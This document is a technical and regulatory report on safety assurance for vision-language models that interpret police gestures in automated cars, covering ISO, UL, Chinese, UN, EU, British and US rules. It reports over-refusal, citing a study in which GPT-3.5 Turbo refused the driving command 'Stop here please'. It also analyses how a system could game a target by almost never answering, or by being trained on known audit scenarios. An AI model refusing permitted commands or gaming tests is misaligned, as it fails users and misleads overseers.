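Meeting the target in one condition is weak evidence that a system will meet it in another. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied software that detects cars with lidar and rejects detections it is unsure about. They set the rejection threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and tested it in another, such as rain. When they treated every frame as independent, some thresholds no longer met their limits at long range or in rain. Because frames from one drive are not independent, they also counted whole recordings, and by that count neither of the two public datasets was large enough to show that any limit was met.

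A gesture test should likewise count each encounter with an officer, not each video frame. A carmaker that has shown success only in daylight also has to show it at night.

Patel and Jung also point out that if the target limits wrong answers as a share of all encounters, a system can meet it by hardly ever answering. A gesture reader that returns "unsure" in 99.5% of encounters and is wrong in the other 0.5% still meets a 1% limit. The carmaker therefore has to report how many officers the model reads correctly as well as how many it misreads.

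### Why nobody can measure the unknown-unsafe area

A long record without dangerous mistakes limits the combined risk from known and unknown scenarios, but it doesn't show how much of that risk is unknown. Good-Turing estimation gives part of the answer. If engineers log 3,000 encounters and 60 kinds appear just once, about 2% of future encounters will be of a new kind. To keep new kinds from using up the whole allowance of one dangerous mistake in 100,000, the model may fail in no more than

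0.00001 / 0.02 = 0.0005

of them, or one in 2,000.

The carmaker can't test that rate on kinds of encounter nobody has seen. It can imitate the problem by leaving some kinds out of development entirely, such as officers with torches or on horseback, and then testing the finished model on them. About 6,000 such encounters without a failure would support a rate below one in 2,000. This argument assumes that unknown encounters are no harder than the held-back ones, which no test can confirm. If the carmaker bought the model, it can't even be sure that the original training data excluded the held-back kinds.

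Simulation can also search area 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates scenes and flags an area 3 scenario when the navigation system breaks a safety limit. Each discovery is useful because engineers can then treat the scenario as known, but the number found doesn't show how many remain.

### ISO/PAS 8800: components built with AI

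ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard. ISO's catalogue already marks it for revision. The document's introduction leaves hazard analysis to the other standards and says that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements, so the document instead guides engineers in building a safety argument for each project.

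*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an example for a stop-sign detector. The table adapts some of the example's requirements to gestures.

| Topic | Stop signs, in Hawkins's example | Gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames | Read a stop signal within two seconds, from at least 52 metres |
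| Relevance of data | Images like those from the car's camera, showing British signs | Video like that from the car's cameras, showing signals used where the car drives |
| Accuracy of labels | Trained labellers and random checks | Labellers who know local signals and record whom each one addresses |
| Completeness | Every workable combination of weather, light, obstruction and damage | The same without damage, but with each gesture |
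| Independence | Separate people prepare the final test data | The same |

The 52 metres is the 28 metres a car travels in two seconds at 50 kilometres per hour, plus the 24 metres it then needs to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. Covering every combination of conditions requires many cases. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light and obstruction, which gives 576 combinations. Eight gestures raise the total to 4,608, before the engineers vary the officer's clothing or position.

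The specification also requires developers to tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle if the model meets its requirements only under some conditions. A model that fails to read officers' gestures at night could still be acceptable if the car called a remote assistant whenever it encountered an officer at night, and if enough assistants were available.

### A model whose training data nobody at the carmaker has seen

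Reusing a trained model isn't forbidden. Hawkins's example starts from a network already trained to perceive roads for an autonomous truck, on the grounds that the two tasks are similar. The carmaker could likewise fine-tune the VLM on its own gesture videos and fully document those videos.

This works less well for a VLM because the carmaker chose it for its general knowledge, which comes from data nobody at the company can inspect. The fine-tuning data offers the least support in the rare scenes where that knowledge matters most.

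A carmaker has to assure a general model that another company developed, and then assure its use in a particular vehicle. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and colleagues at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, calls this a double problem and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models. For instance, ISO/PAS 8800 suggests reward modelling as a way to align a model with human intentions, but the AI developer usually does that, not the carmaker. The carmaker can write instructions into the prompt, but nobody has shown that this is reliable enough for driving.

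Feakins and colleagues also gave four general-purpose models 30 spoken driving commands. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the command "Stop here please". GPT-5.2 took an average of 3.1 seconds to turn speech into a command, and Gemini 3 Flash once took more than 100 seconds. The researchers present these results as proof that such failures can happen, not as estimates of how often they do. Their conclusion that reasoning models are entirely unsuitable for cars is too broad, since NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Edge responds in less than 0.2 seconds on a car computer. But a model that suits a chat service may well refuse a command or respond too slowly at an intersection.

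The carmaker can still test the model on new recordings that the AI developer has never had, insist on a fixed version, and remove the planner's permission to cross a red light on "go". A missed stop signal at a green light would remain dangerous, because no other component reads gestures.

ISO/PAS 8800 also has a clause on measures during operation, with subclauses on collecting field data, evaluating risk and re-evaluating the assurance argument. A misreading doesn't produce a fault code, so the carmaker needs people to review recordings of encounters with officers, including those that ended well. At 780 encounters a week, a year of review that found no dangerous mistakes would support a claim that they occur in fewer than about one in 13,500 encounters. Reviewers would also have to search for officers the car never detected, because those encounters wouldn't appear in a log of the VLM's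 answers.

### ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600: the whole car

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, is a technical specification for designing and testing these systems. A catalogue entry shows that it reached the end of the publication stage in April 2025. It exempts systems that were already in operation or under development, so a carmaker that began developing a robotaxi in 2024 could choose whether to follow it.

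Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft that considered about the same amount of road testing appropriate for Level 3 systems as for current Level 2 systems. The carmaker would learn little about gestures from that much testing. A million test miles would include about 200 encounters with officers, and 200 encounters without a mistake support only the claim that the failure rate is below one in 67. The system-level argument therefore has to combine road tests with simulation, staged encounters and evidence about the car's other safeguards.

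UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires the carmaker to state its own claims in a safety case, support them and track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds. It doesn't set a pass mark for gesture reading. The limits used in this section are invented.

| Claim | Indicator | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The car obeys officers' stop signals | Dangerous violations per 100,000 encounters | 1 |
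| Answers arrive in time | Share of answers that take more than two seconds | 0.1% |
| The VLM seldom invents officers | False reports per 1,000 miles | 1 |
| The tests cover most kinds of encounter | New kinds per 1,000 encounters | 20 |

If an indicator exceeds its limit, the claim needs new support or a correction, even if nobody was hurt. The count of new kinds is especially useful in an open world because it can rise before the first crash, for example when the fleet enters a city whose officers use different signals.

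The carmaker could also measure how often the VLM disagrees with a specialised gesture recogniser. *GestureFuse* (2026) describes one that assigns an officer's body pose to one of nine classes. Reviewers could then examine the encounters where the two disagree. The two methods should share fewer mistakes than two copies of a VLM, but both could still miss an officer hidden behind a van.

UL 4600 also requires independent assessment. An assessor could choose test encounters that the developers haven't seen, and check that the developers set the limits before collecting the data. But the assessor can't fill the gap in the training records if the AI developer won't provide access to them.

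### Do existing standards cover language models?

Priyadershi and Frtunikj state that vision-language-action models are "not yet covered by automotive safety standards". They use ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), as the closest available framework for their noise limits. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also say that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 covers driving features based on vision-language models, because both standards give too little concrete guidance on how to verify such features.

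Other researchers apply the existing documents together. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) calls ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for AI but presents ISO/PAS 8800 as filling the gap. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) applies all three to driving features. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a monitor with formally specified rules can serve as a verifiable safety mechanism under ISO 26262, which would give AI functions a practical route to certification.

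The disagreement is partly about what "covered" means. The standards' stated scope includes the gesture reader. ISO 21448 includes automated driving at Levels 1 to 5, and ISO describes ISO/PAS 8800 as not restricted to particular AI methods. A carmaker therefore can't use the newness of its model as an excuse. But the critics are right that none of the documents specifies how many gestures to test, how to examine unseen training data or what error rate is acceptable.

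Such a monitor helps only if someone can write a rule for it, and a rule to obey the officer would require the monitor to interpret the officer's gestures too.

### What to test again after an update

A new version of the VLM can change how it reads any gesture, including those it used to read correctly. Suppose the old version misreads 30 of 3,000 recorded encounters and the new one misreads 24. The total is lower, but the new version may have corrected 21 mistakes and made 15 new ones. Engineers should examine each of the 15, because one might involve an officer stopping traffic for an ambulance.

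ISO/PAS 8800 has a subclause on retraining, revalidation, renewed approval and redeployment. For the gesture reader, reasonable minimum tests would be:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model weights or a new prompt | All gesture and timing tests, and closed-loop tests with the planner |
| A compressed model or a new chip | Comparison with the old version on every recorded encounter, and timing |
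| A new camera or camera position | Gesture tests with video from the new camera |
| A new city or country | Hazard analysis, and tests with local uniforms and signals |
| A new planner with the same VLM | Closed-loop tests, including late and wrong answers |

The AI developer must also be unable to change the model without the carmaker's agreement. Otherwise the version on the road may not be the one that passed.

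The record of safe encounters doesn't fully carry over to an updated VLM either. If the carmaker updates the VLM every three months, each version meets only about 10,000 officers, enough to support a claim of one dangerous error in 3,400 encounters at best, when the goal was one in 100,000. A separate check for cross traffic that didn't change with the updates could close the gap if it blocked 29 of every 30 wrong moves and its misses were independent of the VLM's errors.

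### Requirements, evidence and gaps

| Document | Requirement for the gesture reader | Evidence for VLMs | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Control faults in the camera, computer and software, here to ASIL B | Established methods for conventional electronics and code | A way to treat wrong answers from a model without a fault |
| ISO 21448 | Find triggering conditions, meet a validation target and address unknown scenarios | Small tests with acted gestures and still photographs, mostly with poor results | Error rates for current VLMs with real officers, by light, weather and place |
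| ISO/PAS 8800 | Justify the data and design, reduce the effect of errors and monitor the model in use | A worked example for stop signs, and tests of general models with spoken commands | Access to the original training data, or an accepted substitute for it |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Show that the whole automated car is safe with the gesture reader in it | No published closed-loop test of a VLM with officers who react to the car | Such a test, with wrong and late answers included |
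| UL 4600 | Maintain a safety case with indicators and independent assessment | Draft safety cases for research models | Indicator data from a fleet, and an assessor with access to the model's records |

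## China's 2026 safety standard and other laws on automated driving

The ISO and UL documents are mostly voluntary for carmakers, but China will soon make a safety case a condition of sale. GB 44721-2026, a mandatory national standard published on July 30, 2026, takes effect on July 1, 2027. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems but not to automated parking, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that the February draft gave already approved models about another year to comply.

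The standard leaves the choice of technology to the maker. Yin and Gong (2026), in *告别单一里程竞赛*, report that it sets no minimum test mileage and doesn't require lidar or a particular number of sensors. A maker that can show its system is safe may therefore let a language model drive.

### The competent, attentive driver

The system must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive human driver and must not create unreasonable risks for its users or anyone else on the road. This wording comes from an explanation of the standard that Webull reposted in August.

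This benchmark, like the British one, is stricter than the human average but harder to measure. Yin and Gong note that the standard gives no number for this driver and that a maker's choice of driving data and scenario weights could change the result.

An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake per 100,000 ordinary encounters, and an attentive driver makes four. Per 100,000 encounters with police officers, the system makes 60 and the driver 10. If officers count for 1% of the total, the system scores 1.6 and the driver 4.1, so the system passes. If they count for 10%, because the maker gives more weight to dangerous situations, the same system scores 6.9 and the driver 4.6, so the system fails.

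Under the ban on unreasonable risk, a regulator could refuse a car that is six times as likely as the driver to misread an officer, even if it accepted that the system performs better than the driver on average.

For some tasks, engineers have already defined a careful driver numerically. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 kilometres per hour, that driver travels about 19 metres before braking. SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026) lists this regulation among the Chinese draft's references. A model of reaction times cannot show whether a competent driver would understand an officer who points at one lane and looks at another. To find out, a maker would have to show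 attentive drivers and its language model the same recorded encounters and compare their decisions.

### The safety file and the audit

Before launching a new model, a maker must submit a safety file covering the system's functions, architecture and operating principles, the risks it creates and the measures against them (Xiao and Ge, 2026, *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*). A 17-page appendix sets out the details.

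Yin and Gong describe the file as claims, reasoning and evidence, which makes it a safety case. In their example, a maker claims that its car can recognise a stationary obstacle on a highway at night. The maker then has to explain how the car perceives obstacles, which light and weather conditions the simulations covered, and what happened in track and road tests.

A maker could use the same form to claim that its car obeys police hand signals at night, but would have difficulty supplying the "operating principles". It can describe a VLM's architecture without being able to explain why a particular gesture produces "go". It might offer the model's written reasons instead, but the experiments on Alpamayo are a good argument against accepting them, since deleting the reasons often left the path almost unchanged.

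The audit covers the carmaker rather than the car, and inspectors check how the company sets safety policy, manages risk, assures safety and improves it over time. According to Xiao and Ge, the audit also covers over-the-air updates, accident response and supplier control, and regulators can repeat it periodically. Supplier control would presumably include the developer of any language model the carmaker buys.

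An audit can show whether a company notices a new kind of failure, looks for similar ones and changes its safety case, which no list of tests can show. This makes audits useful for the long tail of rare situations, although they are weak evidence that a model reads gestures correctly.

### What confirmation tests can confirm

Independent laboratories then test the car on a track, on public roads and in simulation, using three existing national standards. The newest standard, which covers simulation, dates from January 2026 and includes requirements for the simulator's credibility, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide prepared with the help of language models.

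How much these tests prove depends on what they are checking. Suppose a maker's file contains 10,000 scenario results, and the car would actually fail 2% of the scenarios it supposedly passed. A laboratory that repeats 100 of them, chosen at random, finds at least one failure with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

so it would probably catch the maker. But if the car fails in one scenario in 10,000, the same test finds a failure only about 1% of the time. A hundred tests can therefore check whether a file is honest, but they can't measure rare failures.

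Even the check on honesty works only if the laboratory keeps its selection of scenarios secret. A maker that knows the scenarios in advance can train its model on them, and the model may then pass each one without being able to handle a slightly different scene. Laboratories could reduce this problem by changing the officer's clothes, position and gesture in every test, but the tests would still cover only the variations someone had thought of.

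The language model's role determines which rules and tests are relevant. The last column lists tests that would suit each role, though the standards do not prescribe them.

| Role of the language model | Main Chinese rules | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin assistant with no part in the driving | Rules on informing users, where it describes the driving system | Compare its answers with the car's declared limits |
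| Adviser to a driver at Level 2 | The separate standard for driver assistance | Give wrong advice and measure whether the driver notices |
| Adviser to the planner at Level 3 or 4 | GB 44721-2026, as part of the driving system | Drive the whole car with late, missing and wrong answers |
| VLA that drives at Level 3 or 4 | GB 44721-2026 | Drive the whole car in varied scenes, with spoken instructions if it accepts them |

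The driver-assistance standard takes effect earlier, on January 1, 2027. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) lists requirements for functions, data recording and user training.

China is preparing more specific guidance on AI. On November 10, a standards committee published six drafts, including some on testing end-to-end driving systems and assessing the risks of AI in cars. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* classifies them as guidance, so they won't bind manufacturers even when final.

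A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law would also require every automated vehicle model to pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules. The police ministry is drafting a mandatory standard for that test. The officer scene would fit naturally in the test, because Chinese law already puts an officer's directions above the traffic lights.

### Stopping safely

The standard also specifies when a system must stop its normal task and follow what regulators call a minimum-risk strategy. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reports that under the February draft, a Level 3 car must act by itself if the driver ignores a request to take over. The car may move to a place where it doesn't hinder traffic before it stops.

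Using a language model complicates the decision to start the strategy more than it complicates the stop itself. The car can start the strategy if the model answers "unsure", but if the model confidently misreads the officer, only another component, such as a separate checker, can trigger it.

San Francisco's power cut showed that a stopped car can block an ambulance and that remote staff can run out of capacity. Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles address both problems. If a driverless car can't continue, the company must send someone to the scene within 15 minutes. The company must also provide one remote safety officer per car, or one per three cars with special permission. Even at one officer per three cars, a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 officers on duty, compared with Waymo's 70 or so remote assistants. Waymo's assistants only give advice, so the jobs differ, but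 Shanghai's ratio would make far more people available if a whole district lost power. It would also remove much of the financial reason for running a driverless fleet, so it probably suits trials better than a mature service.

### The reported ban on testing with customers' cars

A self-published post on Sina's car site, *自动驾驶技术的安全性如何？* (2026), claims that the standard forbids carmakers from using delivered cars as test platforms and requires them to validate every function before delivery. Neither the explanation reposted by Webull nor SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* mentions such a ban, so it is unconfirmed. The closest support comes from Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association, who told Xiao and Ge that the driver benchmark would help curb the practice of treating customers as test subjects.

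If such a ban exists, its wording matters a great deal for language models. A maker can run a new model silently in customers' cars, record what it would have done and compare that with what the car did. This is one of the few ways to collect real encounters with officers before the model has any influence on the driving. Banning the release of unfinished functions would protect customers, but extending the ban to silent testing would mainly deprive the maker of evidence about rare events.

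### The UN, Europe, Britain and the United States

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, but neither became binding everywhere that day. One of these, Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on July 30. The regulation enters into force six months later, probably on January 30, 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

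The other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries that did not join the 1958 agreement, such as China and the United States. They can write it into their own law, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. China's ministry considers that GB 44721-2026 covers all of the global regulation's core technical requirements.

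Both UN texts require a safety case and a safety management system, so their approach resembles China's. Both texts are likely to change. In November, seven parties, including China, the EU and the United States, proposed at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology.

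The EU has approved driverless vehicles for specific uses since 2022, but only in small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year. Europalov's *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019* (2026), a Norwegian guide to EU law, records a draft amendment that a committee of member states had approved by late January 2026. The EU rules include an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the formula for clean records, a fleet would need 30 million hours without a death to support that rate. If Waymo's cars average 20 miles per hour, their whole record to June covers less than half that many hours.

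The EU's AI Act affects driving systems mostly indirectly. An AI component that is essential to a vehicle's safety counts as high-risk, but the Act leaves the detailed requirements to vehicle law. The European Commission must take the Act's principles into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A maker therefore can't use compliance with the AI Act to prove that its VLA drives safely.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An authorised company, rather than the person in the driving seat, is responsible for how the car drives itself. The government has been consulting on the details and has aimed to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027. The Act's main protections will largely not apply until the scheme starts.

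In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, none of which sets a required level of driving skill. NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls. States can go further, as California did in November when it banned Waymo's cars from freeways.

| | State in early December 2026 | Before cars enter service | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
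| China | Standard takes effect July 1, 2027; traffic law still a draft | Audit, safety file and independent tests | Monitoring and periodic reviews |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Likely to enter into force January 30, 2027 | Safety case and approval | Monitoring and reporting |
| EU | In force for small series; amendment drafted | Approval by a national authority | Reporting to that authority |
| Britain | Act passed; full scheme not yet in force | Authorisation | Monitoring, with power to suspend authorisation |
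| United States | No federal approval scheme | Maker's own certification, and permits in some states | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |

### Rules that reach the conversation

Most of these laws deal with how the car moves. A few also affect what an assistant may say, or what it must disclose.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required systems that talk with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement is easy for a cabin assistant to meet, but it may not directly cover a system that both talks and drives, because the Act exempts high-risk vehicle components from most of its articles. Yet passengers have more reason to know what they are talking to when it controls the steering. Disclosure alone also does little for safety, because a driver can know that a voice is artificial and still believe a false report from it that an officer is waving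 the car on.

Most rules on distraction address where drivers look. New cars in the EU must warn drivers who look away from the road for too long, and NHTSA's voluntary guidelines limit how long a task may draw the driver's gaze. A gaze monitor would probably have classified most drivers in the Maryland road study as attentive while they talked to Gemini, although they missed more signals. China's standard requires Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver can take over. That could include monitoring for mental distraction, but a maker would need a test for it. The maker could request a takeover mid-conversation and compare the driver's response with one from a silent drive.

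Rules in China, Britain and California address misleading claims about automated driving. GB 44721-2026 requires makers to explain a system's limits and the user's duties in the manual, on websites and on in-car displays. China's draft traffic law would forbid descriptions and advertising that don't match the conditions the system was designed for. Since September, guidance from China's Supreme People's Court has provided remedies for false statements about a car's level of automation. Britain's Act makes it an offence for businesses to mislead people into thinking that an unauthorised car can drive itself, and California restricts deceptive names and marketing for driver assistance.

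Legislators wrote these rules mainly for brochures, advertisements and product names. An assistant can make the same claims in a private conversation, in words that nobody at the company approved. If the driver of a Level 2 car asks whether they can read a message and the assistant says "yes", that answer is more dangerous than most advertisements. It isn't clear that a court would treat it as a statement by the carmaker. A regulator could settle this by making the company responsible for what its assistant tells people about the car's abilities.

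The same gap affects investigations. China's Supreme Court allows judges to demand complete records from an automated or assisted car after a crash. If a driver accelerated because of something the assistant said, the driving data will show only that the driver pressed the pedal. Investigators would also need a record of the conversation, which the company may have deleted for privacy.

Liability can also give manufacturers a reason to limit how passengers' requests affect a car's driving. Under China's draft traffic law, the manufacturer or importer is responsible for traffic violations that occur while the automated system is driving, unless it can prove that the system had nothing to do with them. The company would struggle to avoid responsibility if its car ran a red light because a passenger told it to hurry.

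### Approval before sale or correction afterwards

One argument for approval is that people outside the car never agreed to take part in an experiment. The argument is especially strong for software because one bad release can put the same fault in thousands of cars. Nearly three months passed between the Waymo release that led cars to pass school buses and the repair of the last affected car. Approval also forces a company to state its claims before anyone knows how the cars will perform, so it can't redefine success later, as Tesla could with its count of "notable" incidents.

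An approval test, however, would have prevented the school-bus fault only if it had included a loading bus and the conditions that made the car drive on. Developers discover many rare problems only when a large fleet is on the road, and RAND made the same point about measuring safety. Delaying deployment can also lead to more injuries. By Waymo's comparison, its cars have about 12 fewer injury crashes a week than human drivers would over the same distance. If a regulator had kept that fleet off the road for a year, about 600 more injury crashes might have happened.

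That calculation depends on knowing that the applicant is as safe as Waymo, and a regulator can't know this beforehand. A rule that lets good systems onto the road immediately also lets bad ones on. Approval is most valuable when applicants differ greatly in quality and a modest test can tell them apart. It is less valuable for separating two good systems that differ only in rare situations.

Approval can be slow, as it was in China. Yin and Gong report that the government chose nine groups of companies for a pilot in June 2024 and approved the first two Level 3 models in December 2025, with limits on their roads and speeds. Those limits are also a compromise between the two positions, because they let a regulator learn from real traffic while exposing fewer people to the risk.

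The EU's small series limit works similarly. If 1,500 cars each drove 1,000 miles a week, roughly Waymo's average, they would cover 78 million miles in a year. That is enough to compare their injury crash rate with that of human drivers, and to encounter many unusual situations, without exposing every city to the same fault. A cap on fleet size therefore reduces the evidence less than one might expect.

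Updates are the hardest part of any approval scheme, and language models make them more frequent. Shanghai requires official approval before a company updates the software of cars in demonstration operation. This prevents harmful releases but can delay the repair of a known fault. A regulator could let companies impose new restrictions immediately, such as keeping cars away from flooded roads, but require approval for updates that let a car do something new. An update that improved how a car reads gestures would need approval if it let the car cross a red light on an officer's signal.
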